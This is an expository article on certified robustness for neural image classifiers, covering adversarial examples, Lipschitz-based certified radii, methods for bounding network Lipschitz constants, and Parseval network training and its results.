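# Certified robustness for neural classifiers: Lipschitz bounds, Parseval networks and their limits

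## Robustness certificates and the Lipschitz constant

A neural network that classifies images can change its answer when someone alters the image by an amount too small to see. A robustness certificate is a proof that the network's prediction for a particular input will stay the same as long as the change to that input is below a stated size. Research on certified robustness develops methods for computing these certificates and for training networks whose certificates cover large enough changes to be useful. Much of this work relies on the Lipschitz constant of a function, which is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. The constant is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series, according to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026),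 a tutorial on networks with a known constant.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They searched for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and for every network and image they tried, they found one that was hard to see. When they instead added random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable, about half of the digits still received the right label, whereas adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large caused all of them to be misclassified. Accuracy on noisy images is therefore a poor guide to a network's worst-case behavior.

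In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't depend on any unusual property of deep networks. If a score is a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average magnitude m, an adversary can raise it by ε·m·n by shifting each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. For a given ε and m, the increase grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if the weights average 0.1 in magnitude, shifting each value by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raises the score by about 3.

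They argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss (the number training minimizes) with respect to the input, then moves every input value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the attack changed the label that GoogLeNet, then a leading image network, gave to a photograph.

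The size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. Shifting all 3,072 values of the small image by 0.01 gives a change of size 0.01 in ℓ∞ and about 0.55 in ℓ2, while shifting only one value by 0.55 gives 0.55 in both. A claim of robustness therefore has to name both the norm and ε, the maximum perturbation size. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified methods, describes the usual adversary as someone who knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and who may replace the input with any other input within ε of it.

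An attack is a search for a damaging change inside that ball of radius ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a common choice, takes many small gradient steps and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball. Adversarial training runs attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the perturbed inputs correctly. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

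Adversarial training still doesn't prove that a classifier is robust. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that training should ideally minimise the worst loss anywhere in the ball. Adversarial training instead minimises the loss at the point the attack found, which may be well below the worst loss, so a better attack can find a worse point. Other unproven defences have the same weakness. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, recall that Athalye and colleagues found many of the defence papers at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, to be inadequate soon after the conference announced its accepted papers.

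### From a margin to a certified radius

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. A certificate has to work on inputs whose true class is unknown, so for those inputs the margin uses the predicted class instead.

Write s(x) for the vector of all the scores at an input x, and let the double bars stand for the ℓ2 norm. The score vector is L-Lipschitz if, for every input x and every change δ,

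‖s(x + δ) − s(x)‖ ≤ L · ‖δ‖.

The Lipschitz constant is the smallest L that satisfies this condition. Any upper bound on it can be used in what follows, but a looser bound gives a smaller certified radius.

Let i be the predicted class and j any other class. The prediction can only change if some difference sᵢ − sⱼ falls to zero, so the question is how fast such a difference can shrink. Call v = s(x + δ) − s(x) the movement of the score vector. The difference sᵢ − sⱼ then changes by vᵢ − vⱼ, which is the inner product of v with a vector that has 1 in position i, −1 in position j and zeros everywhere else. The length of that vector is √2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and so

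|vᵢ − vⱼ| ≤ √2 · ‖v‖ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

Every score difference is therefore √2·L-Lipschitz. At x itself, each difference between the predicted class and a rival is at least as large as the margin. After the change it is still at least the margin minus √2·L·‖δ‖, and this stays above zero whenever

‖δ‖ < margin / (√2 · L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved the result for ℓ2 in 2018. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states it with a strict inequality, which is safer because two scores may tie at exactly that distance.

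Suppose the two highest scores are 3.1 and 2.6 and L is 1. The margin is 0.5, so the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.354. The Lipschitz bound limits the movement of the whole score vector, and the smallest movement that produces a tie brings both scores to 2.85. That movement has length √(0.25² + 0.25²), which is also about 0.354. Bounding each score separately would give a radius of only 0.25, because it would allow an input change of length 0.25 to lower the top score by 0.25 and raise the runner-up by 0.25 at the same time. The bound on the whole vector rules this out, since the runner-up cannot move if the top score moves by the full 0.25.

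For a general ℓp norm, Luo and colleagues give the factor as 2^(1 − 1/p), provided that L uses the same norm for inputs and scores. For ℓ∞ the factor is 2, and the cruder argument is exact because a bound on the largest change in any score allows both scores to change by the full amount.

Once L is available, computing the certificate takes a single evaluation of the network, because the margin can be read from the scores. The certificate is conservative, since the factor √2·L covers the worst pair of classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version for networks whose last layer is linear. It multiplies a Lipschitz bound for the earlier layers by the distance between the weight vectors of the two classes. Two classes with similar weight vectors then get a smaller constant, and so a larger radius for the same gap in scores.

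L itself adds more slack, for three reasons. The L used in practice is normally an upper bound on the true constant. The true constant describes the steepest place anywhere in input space, which may be far from the image. Even near the image, the steepest direction need not lead to another class. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated these losses for a small, ordinarily trained network. The gap between their computed bound and the true constant shrank the radius by a factor of about 40. Using the global constant instead of the local one shrank it by a further factor of 1.13, and the radius from the local constant was smaller than the smallest change an attack found by a factor of 1.82. Nearly all of the slack therefore came from computing L, which is a separate problem with its own methods. Szegedy and colleagues had noted in 2013 that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but that a large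 bound does not show they exist.

The same constant L also limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. *Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) shows that the expected loss under the worst change of size ε exceeds the ordinary expected loss by at most λ·L·ε. Here λ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss function, which is at most √2 for the standard logarithmic loss in ℓ2. The bound supports training with a small L, but it does not certify any individual image.

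### Why a margin alone proves nothing

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten changes no predictions, and every adversarial example still works. The margins and L both become ten times larger, so the certified radius stays the same.

Brau and colleagues show on a real image that a large margin can mislead. They mapped the margin around one picture from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, for two networks. They compared a ResNet-56, a standard convolutional network with no control on its Lipschitz constant, with a 1-Lipschitz network, whose scores never move further than its input does. The ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

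By the formula, a radius of 0.24 with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. This margin is thirty times smaller than the ResNet-56's 10.2, yet the certified radius is more than three times the distance of 0.07 at which the ResNet-56 changed its prediction. The ResNet-56's Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(√2 · 0.07), or roughly 100, for it to lose a margin of 10.2 within that distance. Assuming a constant of 1 would have wrongly given a certified radius of 7.2.

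Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and the ability to prove it are separate properties. A network trained with heavy data augmentation may be hard to fool even if there is no practical way to prove it. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the exact distance from any input to the decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### Certified accuracy and the two bounds on robustness

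To compare models, researchers fix ε and count. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the certified radius is at least ε. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which no change within ε alters the prediction, whether or not anyone can prove it. Accuracy under attack is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack of size ε. For any sound certifier, meaning one that never reports more robustness than there is,

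certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

The left-hand inequality holds because a correctly classified input with a valid proof is robust, and the right-hand one holds because the attack cannot cause a robust input to be misclassified.

Computing the true radius exactly is infeasible for large networks. For networks with the common ReLU activation (which sets negative values to zero), deciding whether a damaging change exists within ε is NP-complete. Li and colleagues add that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true radius. Researchers therefore bound the radius from above with attacks and from below with certificates. A stronger attack tightens the upper bound by lowering it, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out, and a tighter certificate raises the lower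 bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that failure on either side is ambiguous, because an unsuccessful attack may have missed a damaging change and a loose certificate may fail on a robust network.

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports both figures for BRONet, a network with a controlled Lipschitz constant. The upper bound comes from AutoAttack, a widely used suite of strong attacks. The network correctly classifies 81.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

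| Perturbation size ε (ℓ2) | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.14) | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 (0.28) | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 (0.42) | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

At the largest ε, the true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between 40.4% and 62.6%. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack partly to check the certifier, since an accuracy under attack below the certified accuracy would have revealed an error in it.

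For networks trained without certification in mind, the interval can be nearly useless. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) considers text classifiers and an adversary who replaces words with synonyms. An ordinarily trained Mamba network, which reads text in sequence, kept about 50% accuracy under attack, but the certificates covered none of the documents, so its robust accuracy was somewhere between 0% and about 50%.

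A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently misclassifies an image, a large certified radius only means that it gives the same wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy excludes such cases by using the test set's labels, but a deployed system has no labels for its inputs. In the extreme case, a network gives the same answer to every input, so no change of any size can alter its prediction. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* reports two networks that collapsed in this way during certified fine-tuning, and their certified accuracy equalled their ordinary accuracy. A certified figure therefore means little unless the accuracy on unaltered inputs is reported with it.

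### What the guarantee covers

The derivation of the radius made no assumption about how the adversary finds δ. The guarantee holds for every δ below the limit, so it covers adversaries with full knowledge of the weights and unlimited computing power, as well as attacks that nobody has invented yet. When certified networks are called robust "against strong adversaries", "strong" refers to the adversary's skill and knowledge, not to a larger ε. In the worked example, where the radius is 0.354, the certificate does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same under a change of length 0.36. It also does not cover a rotated image or a sticker on a road sign if the resulting change in pixel values falls outside the ball.

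*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) groups certification methods into three families. Lipschitz methods bound how far the scores can move and calculate the radius from the margin, as above. Relaxation methods, of which interval bound propagation is the simplest, carry bounds on every neuron through the network and check that the predicted class must still score highest. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and certifies the majority vote, but its guarantee holds only with high probability. It also requires thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026).

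## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

Certifying an existing network requires a number L that is at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues gave a simple way to compute such a number. A network is a chain of layers, and if the first layer stretches distances by at most L₁ and the second by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁·L₂. Multiplying the constants of all the layers therefore gives an upper bound for the whole network. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls this the "trivial bound". It takes little compute and is valid as long as no layer's constant is set below its true value.

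### The constant of each layer

A dense layer computes Wx + b. The bias b shifts every output by the same amount and doesn't affect distances, so the layer's Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm is the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. Computing it exactly for an m × m matrix takes on the order of m³ operations. Power iteration, the usual shortcut, starts from a random vector v of length 1, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, and rescales the result to length 1. Each round increases the share of v that lies along the direction W stretches most. After enough rounds, ‖Wv‖ is close to the spectral norm.

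Power iteration approaches the norm from below, because ‖Wv‖ is how much W stretches one particular vector, which cannot exceed the largest possible stretch. Luo and colleagues give an error on the order of (σ₂/σ₁)ᵀ after T rounds, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. After ten rounds, this factor is about 0.001 if σ₂ is half of σ₁, but still about 0.9 if σ₂ is 99% of σ₁. An L that is too small makes the certified radius too large, so stopping early can produce false certificates.

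Brau and colleagues point out that Gram iteration avoids this problem by bounding the norm from above. It works on the whole matrix and uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of all squared entries), which is never smaller than the spectral norm. The singular values of WᵀW are the squares of those of W, so the square root of the Frobenius norm of WᵀW is also an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. Each further round multiplies the current matrix by its own transpose, which squares the singular values again, and takes a correspondingly higher root. The largest singular value soon dominates the Frobenius norm, so the bound converges to the spectral norm of W.

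The matrix W = diag(10, 9) multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 9, so its spectral norm is 10. Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, 13.45, and lowers the bound to 10.01 in four rounds. Four rounds of power iteration, starting from an equal mix of the two directions, give 9.85, which is below the true norm. Gram iteration never underestimates the norm, but it needs a full matrix product in every round, while power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector.

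A convolutional layer is also linear, but its matrix is usually too big to write out. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the matrix is 65,536 by 65,536. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, showed how to run power iteration without writing out the matrix. For a layer f(x) = Wx + b, the gradient of ½‖f(x) − f(0)‖² is WᵀWx, so any deep-learning library can compute each iteration by automatic differentiation. The result still estimates the spectral norm of W from below.

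Fourier analysis gives the exact norm when the image wraps around at its edges. Szegedy and colleagues used a formula of this kind in 2013. A Fourier transform turns a wrapped convolution into a separate matrix multiplication across the channels at each frequency. With the right scaling, the transform preserves lengths, so the norm of the layer is the largest norm among these matrices. The example has 1,024 of them, each 64 by 64.

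With a single channel, each small matrix is a number. A filter that subtracts each pixel's left-hand neighbour from it gives 0 on a constant image. On an image whose columns alternate between 1 and −1, it gives values of 2 and −2, so its norm is 2. Real layers usually pad the image with zeros at the edges. For these layers, applying the Fourier formula to a suitably larger image gives an upper bound on the norm, because the padded layer is part of the larger wrapped one. For use during training, *Fantastic Four* (2019) derives four upper bounds on a convolution's norm that are quick to compute, one of them from the reshaped kernel, and takes the smallest.

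Layers without weights also contribute to the product. ReLU and tanh have a constant of 1. Luo and colleagues corrected the constants of the sigmoid and of softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, to 1/4 and 1/2; earlier work had put both at 1. Overstating a constant reduces the certified radius but keeps the bound valid. Understating one is worse because it can make the bound invalid. For example, GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a constant of about 1.13, so treating it as 1 across twelve layers would understate the product by a factor of about 4.3.

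Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of an image, has a Lipschitz constant of 1 only if the windows don't overlap. Avant and Morgansen (2021) proved this in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, whereas Scaman and Virmaux list the constant simply as 1. If one input value can belong to n windows, it can be the maximum in all of them, and the constant is √n. For example, when windows are three pixels wide and two pixels apart, one input can belong to four of them, so the constant is 2.

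A residual block computes x + φ(x), adding its input to the output of the layers in φ. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1 plus that of φ. These bounds multiply across successive blocks, so the overall bound grows quickly. ResNet-56 has 27 residual blocks, and even if every φ had a constant of 1, the product bound would be 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

### Why the product is loose

Suppose the first layer is diag(10, 0.1) and the second is diag(0.1, 10). Both have a spectral norm of 10, so the product bound is 100. But each layer shrinks the coordinate that the other stretches, so together they return every input unchanged and their true constant is 1. A certificate based on the product would have a radius a hundred times too small, even though both layer norms are exact. Stacking five such pairs raises the bound to 10¹⁰ and leaves the true constant at 1.

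The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Activations can improve or worsen this alignment, but only to a limited extent, since a ReLU either passes a neuron's signal on or blocks it. For example, a network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product bound is 2. The true constant is 1, because only one of the two neurons is active for any nonzero input.

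Scaman and Virmaux worked out how much this can matter in a deep network. They assumed that each layer has one dominant singular value and that the dominant directions of successive layers are random and independent. Under these assumptions, even the pattern of active neurons that preserves the most stretch passes on only about 1/π of it from one wide layer to the next. Five linear layers have four such transitions, so the product is too large by a factor of π⁴, or about 100. Trained layers are not independent, and their second singular values are often not much smaller than the first, so Scaman and Virmaux treat this factor as the largest improvement a sharper method could give.

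On real networks, the factors multiply into very large numbers. The layer bounds that Szegedy and colleagues reported for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, have a product of about 790,000, although their geometric mean over the eight weight layers is only 5.5. The product leaves out AlexNet's three overlapping pooling layers, which together can increase the bound by a factor of 8.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

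Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is infeasible for large networks. Scaman and Virmaux proved that the problem is NP-hard even for two-layer networks with ReLU activations. LipMIP, an integer-programming method, computes exact constants in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, but Avant and Morgansen note that it can handle only very small networks.

Scaman and Virmaux proposed a compromise called SeqLip. It splits the network into pairs of consecutive layers and, for each pair, looks for the pattern of active neurons that gives the largest stretch. It can try every pattern when a layer has at most about 20 neurons. For wider layers they used a greedy search, which came within 1% of the optimum wherever they could check it. But the greedy search can miss the worst pattern and return too small a number, so its result is not a guaranteed upper bound.

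LipSDP, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds all the layers jointly and keeps the guarantee. It starts from a property of ReLU: if the input to a neuron changes by a, its output changes by some amount c between 0 and a, and so c·(a − c) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest t, together with a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 for each hidden neuron, such that

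‖change in scores‖² − t·‖δ‖² + 2·Σ λᵢ·cᵢ·(aᵢ − cᵢ) ≤ 0

for every input change δ and all values of the cᵢ. The sum is never negative for a real ReLU network, so the inequality implies that the squared change in the scores is at most t·‖δ‖². The square root of t is then a valid L. The search for t is a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimisation over matrices.

In the diagonal example, with ReLUs between the two layers, the weights λ = (0.01, 100) satisfy the inequality with t = 1. LipSDP therefore finds the true constant, 1, whereas the product bound is 100. Its bound is tighter because the inequality contains both weight matrices and so depends on how their directions line up.

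An early version of LipSDP also attached weights to pairs of neurons, but other researchers found counterexamples to it, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses only one weight per neuron. LipSDP is still hard to scale because the matrix in the program grows with the depth of the network. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes several ways to address this. ECLipsE, for example, processes the network layer by layer, so its memory use does not grow with depth, and its bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. ECLipsE may not find the best weights, but any weights that satisfy the inequality prove a bound.

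Another way to tighten L is to bound it only near the image being certified, where many neurons cannot change state. Avant and Morgansen take a ball of radius ε around the image and compute, layer by layer, the largest value that each ReLU's input can reach within it. If that value is not positive, the neuron outputs zero throughout the ball, and they drop its row from the weight matrix.

A neuron that is off at the image but might switch on gets a reduced slope. If its input is −1 at the image and can reach at most 0.25, its output rises by at most 0.25 while its input moves by 1.25, so the slope is 0.2 instead of the 1 used in the global bound. The norm of the reduced matrix is the layer's local bound, and ε times this bound is the size of the ball that enters the next layer.

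The resulting L holds only for changes up to ε, and it rises towards the global bound as ε grows. Avant and Morgansen therefore increase ε for as long as ε·L stays below the margin divided by √2, and take the largest ε that passes as the certified radius. Their radii were orders of magnitude larger than those from the global bound, but a single evaluation of the network is no longer enough to compute the certificate. On a desktop graphics card, the computation for one image and one value of ε took 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16, a deeper image classifier.

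### Sampled estimates

It is much easier to measure how steep a network is at many points and report the largest value, but this gives only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, since the network may be steeper between the samples. CLEVER, a method from 2018, is meant to correct for this. It samples gradients near an image, records the largest norm in each batch, and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. It uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. Luo and colleagues say that CLEVER scales well and often gives tight estimates, but provides no formal certificate. The fit extrapolates from the sampled points, and a network can be much steeper in a small region that the samples miss.

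Sampled values and proven bounds can be extremely far apart. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) compares them for the convolutional parts of two trained networks.

| Network | Upper bound from the layers | Largest sampled stretch |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2,510 | 0.0073 |
| GoogLeNet | 9.67 × 10¹² | 0.048 |

The true constants lie between the sampled values and the product bounds. The product bound is about 340,000 times the sampled value for AlexNet and 2 × 10¹⁴ times for GoogLeNet. The looseness of the product bound may not explain the whole gap, because the sampled values are probably far too low as well.

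### Attention

All the methods so far assume that each layer has a finite Lipschitz constant. Dot-product attention, the central operation of transformers, does not have one on unbounded inputs. An attention layer receives a sequence of vectors called tokens and replaces each with a weighted average of (linearly transformed) tokens. The weights come from applying softmax to inner products between tokens. The inner products rule out a finite constant because they multiply the input by itself. Softmax does have a finite constant, which *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves is 1/2 in every ℓp norm. The paper's measurements on vision transformers with up to 632 million parameters stay below that value.

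Suppose a self-attention layer has three tokens, each a single number, with values 0, a and −a, and all the layer's weights are 1. The first token's inner products with all three tokens are zero, so it averages them equally and its output is 0. If the first token moves from 0 to a small number t, its inner products become roughly 0, ta and −ta. This shifts weight from −a towards a, and the output moves by about t·(1 + 2a²)/3. The output therefore moves about 67 times as far as the input for a = 10 and about 6,700 times as far for a = 100. This ratio grows without limit as a increases, so no single Lipschitz constant L holds for every a.

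Pixel values are bounded, so an image transformer has a finite Lipschitz constant on its actual inputs, but the available bounds are large. One that Luo and colleagues quote contains the factor n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens, multiplied by the squared size of the input. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into patches of 16 by 16 has 196 tokens, so n(n + 1) alone is 38,612.

*Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives a finer local bound that depends on how the attention weights are spread. When a token puts nearly all its weight on one other token, softmax barely responds to small changes in its input, so the corresponding term in the bound is close to zero. Softmax's local Lipschitz constant reaches its maximum of 1/2 when the weight is split evenly between two tokens.

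The alternative is to replace the inner product. Brau and colleagues describe using the negative squared distance between tokens instead, which gives a finite constant that grows with sequence length. LipsFormer uses a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by the spread of a token's values, so it can amplify changes without limit as that spread approaches zero.

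These designs have so far done more to stabilise training than to certify predictions. Brau and colleagues wrote in their 2026 tutorial that they knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipNeXt*, one of the strongest certified image models of 2026, uses other design choices from the transformer era but omits attention. It moves information between image positions by shifting parts of the representation, which preserves vector lengths exactly.

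### The radius for an ordinarily trained network

AlexNet illustrates how small a radius the product bound can certify in practice. Suppose it classifies an image with a margin of 10.2, the margin of the ResNet-56 in the earlier CIFAR-10 example. With L at 790,000, the certified radius is 10.2/(√2 · 790,000), or about 0.000009. Even with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit image moves one value by 1/255, or about 0.004. This is more than 400 times the radius, so the certificate covers no 8-bit image except the original, and would cover no others even if the bound were a hundred times tighter.

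A tighter bound can certify a larger radius, but never one beyond the distance at which the prediction changes. For the ResNet-56, that distance was only about 0.07. Ordinary training does nothing to increase it, so larger certificates require training that gives the network a small L and keeps its decision boundaries away from the data.

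## Parseval training: method, results and what it guarantees

In 2017, Cisse and colleagues proposed Parseval networks as a way to keep L small during training. The method aims to hold the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at 1 or below, so that the product of these constants can't grow with depth. The output layer, which produces the scores, gets only weight decay (a standard penalty on the squared weights), and its norm then determines the bound for the whole network.

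Parseval training aims to keep L small for two reasons. The first is that the bound described earlier, λ·L·ε, on how much an adversary can raise the expected loss shrinks in proportion to L. The second is a theorem of Xu and Mannor, by which L also limits the gap between a network's average loss on its training images and its expected loss on new ones. Another term in that theorem depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the input space, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so for images the theorem is more a reason to keep L small than a source of usable numbers.

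### Orthonormal rows

If a weight matrix W has no more rows than columns, its singular values all equal 1 exactly when its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and any two rows are perpendicular. The entries of WWᵀ are the inner products between rows, so the condition is WWᵀ = I. A matrix that satisfies it is a Parseval tight frame, which extends orthogonal matrices to non-square shapes.

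A matrix can have a spectral norm above 1 even if every row has length 1. If a matrix has two rows, both (1, 0), its spectral norm is √2, and with n such rows it is √n. Cisse and colleagues used this to distinguish their method from weight normalisation, an earlier technique that rescales individual rows.

Orthonormality is a stricter condition than a Lipschitz bound requires, since a matrix can have a spectral norm of 1 while most of its singular values are close to zero. Cisse and colleagues chose the stricter condition because they considered it impractical to compute the largest singular value throughout training. With orthonormal rows, that value is always 1, so it does not need to be computed.

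To pull W towards this condition, they used the penalty

R(W) = (β/2) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength. In terms of the singular values σᵢ, the penalty is β/2 times the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)², so it is zero only when they all equal 1.

Cisse and colleagues wrote WᵀW instead of WWᵀ, and Luo and colleagues repeat this in their 2026 review. If W has more columns than rows, WᵀW cannot be the identity because its rank is too low. The slip does not affect training, because the two versions of the penalty differ only by a constant and so have the same gradient.

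### One small correction per training step

Each gradient step on the classification loss moves W away from orthonormality. Minimising the penalty fully after every step would restore it, but this is expensive and could carry the weights far from where the gradient had put them. Cisse and colleagues settled for a single correction after each step:

W ← (1 + β)·W − β·WWᵀW.

The correction leaves the singular directions of W alone and changes each singular value separately:

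σ ← σ + β·σ·(1 − σ²).

Singular values above 1 fall and those between 0 and 1 rise, but the speed depends heavily on β. Cisse and colleagues chose β = 0.0003 for their CIFAR networks. With that β, one update changes a singular value of 1.2 by 0.0003 · 1.2 · (1 − 1.44), or only about −0.00016.

With β = 1/2, the same formula takes 1.2 to 0.936, then 0.994, then 0.99995. This is the Björck iteration, a standard algorithm for finding a nearby orthogonal matrix. Near 1, each step turns an error e into roughly −1.5·e², so the error soon becomes negligible. The iteration can diverge if a singular value starts too high. For example, 2.5 becomes about −4.1 and keeps growing in magnitude. Brau and colleagues therefore recommend first rescaling W to a spectral norm of at most 1.

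The small β matters because the gradient of the classification loss can cancel the correction. At σ = 1.05 and β = 0.0003, the correction removes about 0.00003 per step. If the gradient raises that singular value by the same amount each step, it stays at 1.05. In a plain chain of 28 layers, each with a largest singular value of 1.05, the product is 1.05²⁸, or about 3.9. A certificate that assumed L = 1 for this chain would give a radius nearly four times too large.

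*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) identifies this problem and notes that the weights may be far from orthonormal when the gradients are large relative to the correction. The paper reports the effect in networks trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, although Parseval training still regularised those networks usefully. It warns particularly about stopping training early. In the CIFAR experiments of Cisse and colleagues, the learning rate, which scales the gradient steps, fell from 0.1 to 0.0008 while β stayed the same, so the correction was weakest relative to the gradient steps early in training.

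Even one correction takes a lot of computation in a large dense layer. Cisse and colleagues reduced this by correcting only a random subset of the rows at each step. The computation grows with the square of the number of rows, so correcting 30% of them, as they did in their dense networks, takes about 9% of the computation. However, any given pair of rows is then corrected against each other in only about one step in eleven. Convolutional kernels are small enough to correct in full.

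### Convolutions and residual blocks

A convolution applies the same small kernel at every position. Cisse and colleagues bounded the convolution's norm by splitting it into two operations. The first, which they called unfolding, copies the window of inputs around each position. The second multiplies every window by one matrix W, the kernel reshaped to have one row per output channel.

For a one-dimensional signal and a kernel of width 2k + 1, each input value appears in at most 2k + 1 windows. Unfolding therefore multiplies squared distances by at most 2k + 1, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most √(2k + 1)·‖W‖. Keeping the rows of W orthonormal and multiplying the output by (2k + 1)^(−1/2) reduces this bound to 1.

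In two dimensions, the number of copies is the kernel's height times its width, so a 3 by 3 kernel produces 9 copies and needs division by 3, the square root of 9. Tsuzuku and colleagues tightened the count for kernels that skip positions. A 3 by 3 kernel that moves two pixels at a time covers each input at most four times, so dividing by 2 is enough.

The unfolding bound always holds but is often loose. Tsuzuku and colleagues also proved that the norm of the convolution is at least ‖W‖, so after division by 3 the true Lipschitz constant of a Parseval layer is between 1/3 and 1. A kernel that copies the central pixel has a norm of 1 before the division and 1/3 after it. Ten such layers would shrink the difference between any two inputs by a factor of about 59,000, but the bound would still be 1.

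Residual blocks need a different change, since the sum x + φ(x) can double distances even when φ has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A Parseval network instead computes α₁·x + α₂·φ(x), where both coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1. The block's constant is then at most α₁ + α₂ = 1.

Gradient descent updates the coefficients and can break these conditions, so a projection restores them after every step. The projection finds the closest valid pair by subtracting the same number from both coefficients and setting any negative result to zero. For example, (0.7, 0.5) becomes (0.6, 0.4), while (1.3, 0.1) becomes (1, 0), which makes the block pass its input through unchanged.

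### Results under a one-step attack

The main experiments used wide residual networks, which have fewer layers than standard residual networks but more channels in each. Cisse and colleagues trained 28-layer versions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar benchmark with 100 classes, and a 16-layer version on SVHN, a set of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The ordinary baseline networks used weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to a standard spread. On the CIFAR datasets, they also trained both Parseval and ordinary networks adversarially, replacing half of each batch with examples from a one-step attack.

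*Parseval Networks* tests all its networks with the fast gradient sign method and measures the size of a change δ to an image x by the signal-to-noise ratio, 20·log₁₀(‖x‖/‖δ‖), so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. The change has about 1/316 of the image's ℓ2 norm at a ratio of 50, 1/100 at 40, and about 1/45 at 33.

| Dataset and training | Network | Unaltered | Ratio 50 | Ratio 40 | Ratio 33 |
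|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | Ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| | Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Ordinary | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| | Parseval | 96.08% | 92.51% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, standard | Ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| | Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
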